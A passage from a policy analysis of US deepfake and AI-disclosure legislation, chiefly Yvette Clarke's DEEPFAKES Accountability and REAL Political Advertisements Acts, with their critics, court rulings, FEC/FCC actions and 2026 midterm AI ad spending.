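This objection is weaker than it looks, because the definition already covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and a plaintiff or prosecutor normally has to prove each part of a definition. The separate exception makes this less clear, but one more sentence in the bill could settle it. EFF's more serious objection is that some satire relies on "momentary confusion". It cited a fake video, made that June, of Mark Zuckerberg boasting about stolen data. The parody exception may not protect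 a satirist who fools reasonable people, even for a minute.

The bill has included two other safeguards since at least 2021. A producer could ask the attorney general whether a planned work needs a label and get an answer within 30 days. The attorney general could not take action against a producer who relied on that answer in good faith, but the person depicted could still sue. Thirty days is also far too long to wait for a joke about this week's news. The attorney general could also waive the rules for categories of work if a producer showed that they would impede lawful speech, but this would let a presidential appointee decide whether to exempt satire of the president.

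EFF also objected that the bill imposed criminal penalties without proof of harm. The text since 2021 only partly addresses this objection. Prosecutors would have to show a credible threat if they alleged election interference or incitement to violence, but only intent in cases involving sexual imagery. Advisory opinions and waivers would not add a requirement to prove harm.

EFF also complained that the bill doesn't define "humiliate", and no version has. Since 2021 at the latest, the word has affected criminal liability only in cases of sexual imagery, where its meaning is fairly clear. Lipkowitz also called "diplomatic conflict" vague. That phrase is now the bigger problem, because an unflattering fake of a foreign leader could plausibly cause such a conflict.

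EFF objected to the exemption for government personnel, which is in every version of the bill, and no safeguard resolves that objection. Federal employees could make unlabeled deepfakes "in furtherance of public safety or national security", though a convincing government video would still need provenance data unless the attorney general exempted that type of video. The exemption is so broad that it might cover deceiving the public. An exemption limited to approved undercover operations would be easier to defend.

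The most damaging objection is that malicious makers won't comply, particularly those abroad. Armand Cucciniello, a former Defense Department strategist, compared the bill to forcing "a burglar to alert the homeowner before the break-in" in the Washington Examiner's *Bill won't stop meddling in 2020 elections, say technology experts* (2019). The bill would apply abroad if the maker or the victim is a US citizen or permanent resident, but that does not help anyone find an anonymous maker. A victim who could not find or reach the maker could bring a case against the deepfake itself. The court could declare the deepfake probably false and take the maker's profits, but could not order its removal.

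The bill would be more effective against deepfake makers whom victims can identify. Schapiro (2020), in *Deep Fakes Accountability Act*, preferred to rely on existing copyright, criminal and tort law, arguing that the bill's broad definition would burden legitimate users and fill the courts. Lipkowitz thought existing law was poorly suited to deepfakes. Lipkowitz has the better argument on proof, since a missing label is easier to prove than defamation, but Schapiro is right that the definition covers too much.

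### Would labels help viewers?

Clarke defended the labels to Saliba (2023), in *Bill would criminalize 'extremely harmful' online 'deepfakes'*, saying they would "establish a baseline so we can discern who is intending to harm us". She expected First Amendment challenges but believed the bill's text, drafted with legal advice, was sound.

Requiring labels makes sense as a legal baseline, because a maker who ignores a clear duty is easier to punish. But neither genuine recordings nor the most malicious fakes would have labels, so a missing label would do little to help viewers judge whether a video is real, and could even mislead them. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings.

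Viewers need help identifying deepfakes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which participants could tell deepfake images from real ones only 62% of the time, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Image generators have improved greatly since then.

Provenance data often fails to reach viewers. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's provenance data, and platforms can discard or ignore the data in files they receive. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with provenance data to eight major platforms. Only YouTube told users anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description. A watermark inside the picture can survive copying better, but in 2020 Lipkowitz considered watermarks easy to remove.

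Even a label that people see and believe has a limited effect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants deepfake videos of people confessing to wrongdoing, with and without warnings. The warnings reduced the videos' influence, but some participants who accepted that a video was fake still relied on it when judging guilt. A label on the principal's recording would probably help her, but it would not fully restore her reputation.

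### What Congress enacted instead

Labels are least useful for sexual deepfakes, which humiliate their victims even when everyone knows they are fake. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. According to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*, platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up systems that remove such images within 48 hours of a valid notice. The law does not require labels, and labeling an image as fake is no defense.

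The House passed the Take It Down Act 409–2, with no Democrat opposed, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 28, 2025* (2025). Its narrow subject helps explain the margin, because intimate images raise fewer free speech problems than political ones do. Clarke proposed letting victims sue the makers of deepfakes, but the law does not give them that right. The DEFIANCE Act would give it to victims of sexual deepfakes. That bill passed the Senate in January 2026 but has stalled in the House, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*.

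### Moving the duty to AI companies

Newer labeling bills rely less on the honesty of individual makers. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act in April 2026 with one Democrat and one Republican. It would require companies that offer generative AI applications to put a machine-readable disclosure in the images, video and audio their products create, and to take reasonable measures to prevent its removal. Large platforms would have to show the disclosure to users and could not remove it. In July, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced a bipartisan bill to require clear labels on AI-made material and on chatbots, according to Maui Now's *Schatz introduces AI-generated content transparency bill* (2026).

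Foushee's approach would work better against careless or lazy deceivers, who would have to remove a label instead of failing to add one. It would also burden individual speakers less, because the company adds the disclosure, which need not interrupt the work. A determined deceiver could still run a modified model on his own computer. The bill also covers only generative AI, so it would not apply to the slowed-down Pelosi video.

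S&P Global (2026) named three original sponsors of Foushee's bill, and Clarke was not among them. It is unclear whether she supports either proposal. Her 2023 text contains weaker versions of both main duties in Foushee's bill. It would require software and platforms to be able to add labels but let users decide whether to add them.

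## The REAL Political Advertisements Act and the 2024 election

In April 2023, after President Joe Biden announced he would run again, the Republican National Committee (RNC) released an ad imagining his second term. It used realistic AI-generated images of an attack on Taiwan, an overwhelmed southern border and armored patrols in American streets. The Washington Examiner's *House Democrat introduces legislation to combat AI in political ads* (2023) notes that text in the upper left read "Built entirely with AI imagery". A week later, on May 2, Clarke introduced the Require the Exposure of AI-Led (REAL) Political Advertisements Act, H.R. 3044. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Michael Bennet and Cory Booker introduced a companion bill, S. 1596, on May 15, according to the Office of Sen. Michael Bennet's *Bennet, Klobuchar, Booker Push to Regulate AI-Generated Content in Political Ads* (2023).

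### What the bill would require

Federal law already requires many political ads to name who paid for them. The *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023) would require a second statement on the same ads if they contained an image or video footage generated "in whole or in part" with AI. The requirement would cover ads by candidates, parties and other political committees. It would also cover anyone else's ads if they urge a vote for or against a federal candidate, ask for campaign contributions, or count as "electioneering communications", which mention a federal candidate shortly before an election.

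Electioneering communications currently include only ads on broadcast, cable or satellite. The bill would add ads that someone pays to place or promote on websites and apps with at least 50 million monthly US visitors. It would mostly not cover free posts, because the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, generally regulates online material as advertising only if someone pays to place or promote it. A campaign could still post an unlabeled AI video on its own account and let supporters spread it.

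The disclaimer would have to be "clear and conspicuous", and the bill describes formats that automatically qualify. A video with sound would qualify if it showed a written statement for at least four seconds, in letters at least as large as most of the ad's text, and included a spoken statement of at least three seconds. Both would have to come at the beginning or end.

The FEC would have 120 days to define AI-generated content, set criteria for recognizing it and decide what the disclaimer must say. Campaigns would have to comply from January 1, 2024, whether or not the FEC had finished. If the bill had become law after early September 2023, campaigns might have had to label AI images before the FEC had defined them.

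The bill relies on the FEC's ordinary civil penalties rather than creating its own. These penalties can equal the amount spent on an unlawful ad but require the votes of four commissioners.

### Two test cases

The bill would have changed little about the RNC's ad, which already had a small label saying its images came from AI. The RNC could have guaranteed compliance by enlarging the text and adding a spoken version, though the FEC could have decided that the existing label was conspicuous enough. The bill might not have applied if the RNC had posted the ad without paying to promote it.

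The second case, a more serious deception, came in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received robocalls in which a clone of Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Clarke's bill would not have required a label on the calls, because it covers only communications that contain AI-generated images or video footage. The bill specifies how to speak a disclaimer in an "audio communication", but that provision applies to almost nothing, because phone calls and radio ads cannot contain images. A television ad that played a cloned voice over a genuine photograph would not need a label either.

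Clarke's bill would not have covered radio ads, which looks like a drafting mistake. In a July 2023 City & State interview, *Yvette Clarke sounds alarm about AI in political messaging*, she said the easiest first step was to put disclaimers on television and radio ads.

Requiring disclosure for audio would probably not have stopped the robocalls, since a caller trying to keep people from voting has no reason to announce that the voice is fake. Older law was more useful. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone service, fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The FCC also ruled in February 2024 that AI voices are "artificial" under existing robocall law, so callers who use them need the recipient's consent.

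### Letters to Meta and X

While the bill waited in committee, Clarke pressed social media companies to act voluntarily. On October 5, 2023, she and Klobuchar wrote to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Linda Yaccarino of X, warning of a "dangerous deluge" of election misinformation, according to her office. In the letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, they asked whether the companies required advertisers to disclose AI content and, if not, when they would. They also asked how the companies checked the authenticity of ads and handled complaints, and set a deadline of October 27.

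Google had already announced such a rule, to start in mid-November, and Meta announced its own on November 8. FedScoop's *Meta unveils new rules for AI-generated content in political ads* reports that advertisers must disclose when they use AI to alter footage of a real event, depict a person who does not exist or an event that did not happen, or make someone appear to say or do something they did not. X does not appear to have published a reply.

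The letter may have led Meta to act sooner, but Google's example and the approaching election also put pressure on the company. Meta's rule is better targeted than Clarke's bill. It covers making someone appear to say something they didn't, and it focuses on depictions that could mislead, whereas the bill covers any AI image.

### The FCC and the FEC

In May 2024, the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed requiring disclosure of AI content in political ads on radio and television. Clarke applauded Rosenworcel the same day and blamed "a lack of congressional action" for leaving deceptive ads unchecked, according to her office. In July, the FCC formally proposed the rule, which would require broadcasters to announce on air that an ad contained AI-generated content and record this in their public files.

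The FCC's proposal would have covered radio, which Clarke's bill did not, but not most online ads. It also started a dispute over jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) reports that the FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, accused the FCC of intruding on his agency's authority, while its Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, welcomed the FCC's expertise. The FCC did not adopt the rule before the election, and the proposal was still pending in September 2025, according to Biometric Update.

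The FEC had been considering a narrower step. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, asked it in 2023 to declare that the law against "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deceptive AI content. The commissioners deadlocked on a first petition in June, then voted unanimously in August to seek comments on a second, and received more than 2,000. On September 19, 2024, they declined to write a new rule. They instead issued an interpretation that the existing law applies regardless of the technology used, as described in the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024).

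That law is much narrower than its name suggests. It bars candidates from pretending to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, and bars anyone from raising money by posing as a candidate or party. A campaign could break the law by mailing a letter on its opponent's letterhead, but generally not by running a deepfake of the opponent confessing to a crime, as long as it correctly named itself as the sponsor.

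In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, Cooksey argued that the FEC had no general power over deceptive AI ads. As evidence, he cited several bills, including Clarke's unpassed REAL Act, that would give the agency new authority over AI, and he concluded that it should not act as though it already had that authority. His reasoning is sound for disclaimers, because no existing provision requires advertisers to reveal how they made an image.

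### Harmless images and dishonest advertisers

The bill's worst flaw is how broadly it requires disclaimers. A candidate who used AI to replace a gray sky with a blue one would need the same disclaimer as a candidate who fabricated an opponent's arrest. The spoken statement alone would take up a fifth of a 15-second ad. If most ads eventually use some AI, voters will see the label so often that they learn little from it. The FEC could reduce the problem through its definition, but it would struggle to exempt the sky edit because the bill covers content generated with AI "in whole or in part".

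The bill would not cover deception by older methods. Cooksey cited a 1950 mailer in which Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff combined two photographs to make it look as if Senator Millard Tydings was talking with a former Communist leader. Under Clarke's bill, a campaign that made the same composite today without generative AI would not need a disclaimer.

As with the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, critics doubted that dishonest people would comply. Two FEC commissioners raised this doubt about a "rogue actor" in the FEC's *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 USC 30124* (2024). Clarke had already told the Washington Post in 2023 that some people "will not want to disclose" their use of AI. The objection is weaker against this bill because the FEC knows whom to fine. The bill's main targets are candidates, parties and super PACs, which register with the agency, report their spending and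 already name themselves in their ads.

### Why a disclaimer is easier to defend than a ban

The First Amendment gives political speech during campaigns some of its strongest protection. Ari Cohn of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, told senators in 2023 that voters should judge for themselves what is true and false in politics (O'Brien, 2023, *Amy Klobuchar just put Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg on notice*).

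His argument is strongest against bans. Klobuchar also sponsored the bipartisan Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would prohibit "materially deceptive" AI media about federal candidates. She said an ad like the RNC's would probably be illegal under the proposed rules. Banning an openly labeled picture of an imaginary future would be hard to justify, but Clarke's bill would let the RNC keep every image in its ad.

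A California case shows how courts may treat the stricter approach. The state's law AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive election deepfakes. In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it a "blunt tool" that endangered protected speech. He left in place a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only material, which he did not consider unduly burdensome, but objected to the labels for parody videos because the required lettering could fill the whole screen. In August 2025, he ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment.

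That same month, Mendez struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. He relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the decision has little bearing on disclaimers that advertisers add themselves.

Clarke's bill would have better prospects in court than either California law. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on political ads while striking down limits on corporate election spending, and Cooksey himself cited the decision when saying that disclosure restricts speech less than other regulation does. But those disclaimers tell voters who is speaking, not how the speaker made an image, and a court might question why voters need the disclosure Clarke proposes for a picture of a blue sky. A bill limited to realistic, misleading content would be easier to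 defend.

### From 2024 to the 2026 midterms

Clarke predicted that AI ads would be "an integral part" of campaigning in 2024, which was one election too early. Cooksey wrote in September 2024 that federal campaigns had made little use of AI beyond a few well-known examples. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI in elections around the world for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no deceptive intent in half of them, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Their sample included only known cases, so they could not rule out undetected fakes.

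Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the 2026 ads. Clarke called generative AI "neutral ground" between the parties in 2023, but a disclaimer rule would now fall mostly on Republicans, which will make Republican votes for it harder to win.

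Some of the ads were plainly fanciful. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) describes a "satirical" one with fake footage of Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen. Others were harder to classify. The National Republican Senatorial Committee made deepfakes of Senator Chuck Schumer and the Texas candidate James Talarico reciting written comments. If a candidate wrote the words, the ad quotes him accurately in fake footage. A disclaimer suits this case well because voters can weigh the words while knowing that the footage is fake.

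Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Travis Ridout and Michael Franz, political scientists who track the ads, attribute much of this lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). The missing labels are the best evidence for Clarke's bill, because identifiable campaigns could easily have added them. Dale Leal (2026) observed in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that it was still unknown in late October whether the ads had changed any votes.

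### Morelle's 2026 bill and the FEC's missing quorum

No federal law specifically requires political ads to disclose their use of AI. The REAL Act lapsed at the end of the 2023–24 Congress without a committee vote. The Senate Rules Committee approved a revised disclaimer bill from Klobuchar, S. 3875, in May 2024, but that bill did not become law either.

The current House proposal is H.R. 9922, introduced on July 23, 2026, by Joseph Morelle of New York, the top Democrat on the House Administration Committee, which handles election bills. U.S. Congress' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026) lists four original cosponsors, all Democrats, and Clarke is not among them. The bill corrects both main defects in Clarke's bill by adding audio and covering only content that is "substantially" AI-generated. The other details below come from PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Transparency in Elections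 Act of 2026*.

| | Clarke's bill (2023) | Morelle's bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Content that needs a label | Images and video, wholly or partly AI-generated | Images, video and audio, substantially AI-generated or materially altered with AI |
| Cropping and color fixes | No express exemption | Exempt |
| Penalty | The FEC's ordinary penalties | Up to $50,000 per ad |
| Deadline for FEC rules | 120 days | 90 days |
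| Cloned-voice robocall | No label | Probably a spoken label |

Morelle's bill would still cover some harmless uses of AI. In 2026, Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois, used AI to enhance the voice of a supporter, former Representative Bobby Rush, whose vocal cords had been damaged by throat cancer. Clarke's bill would not have required a label for the voice, but Morelle's might, even though Rush was willing and the AI only helped him speak.

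The proposed fine may be too small. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 AI ads by early September, with average spending of roughly $490,000 per ad. A wealthy campaign could treat a $50,000 fine as a 10% surcharge. The bill would still speed up enforcement, partly by letting the FEC treat a failure to answer its notice as an admission.

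The FEC could not currently enforce either bill. It has lacked a quorum since spring 2025, so it cannot issue rules or penalize violations, as Garrett (2025) explains. Even if Congress had passed Clarke's bill in 2023, the agency could not have fined anyone during the midterms. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that more than 300 cases are waiting. On December 1, a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees who would join the two remaining Democrats. That would restore the quorum, but a rule or penalty needs four votes, so all four commissioners would have to agree.

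Morelle told Axios that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority if Democrats won the House. His bill lapses in January, so he will have to introduce it again.
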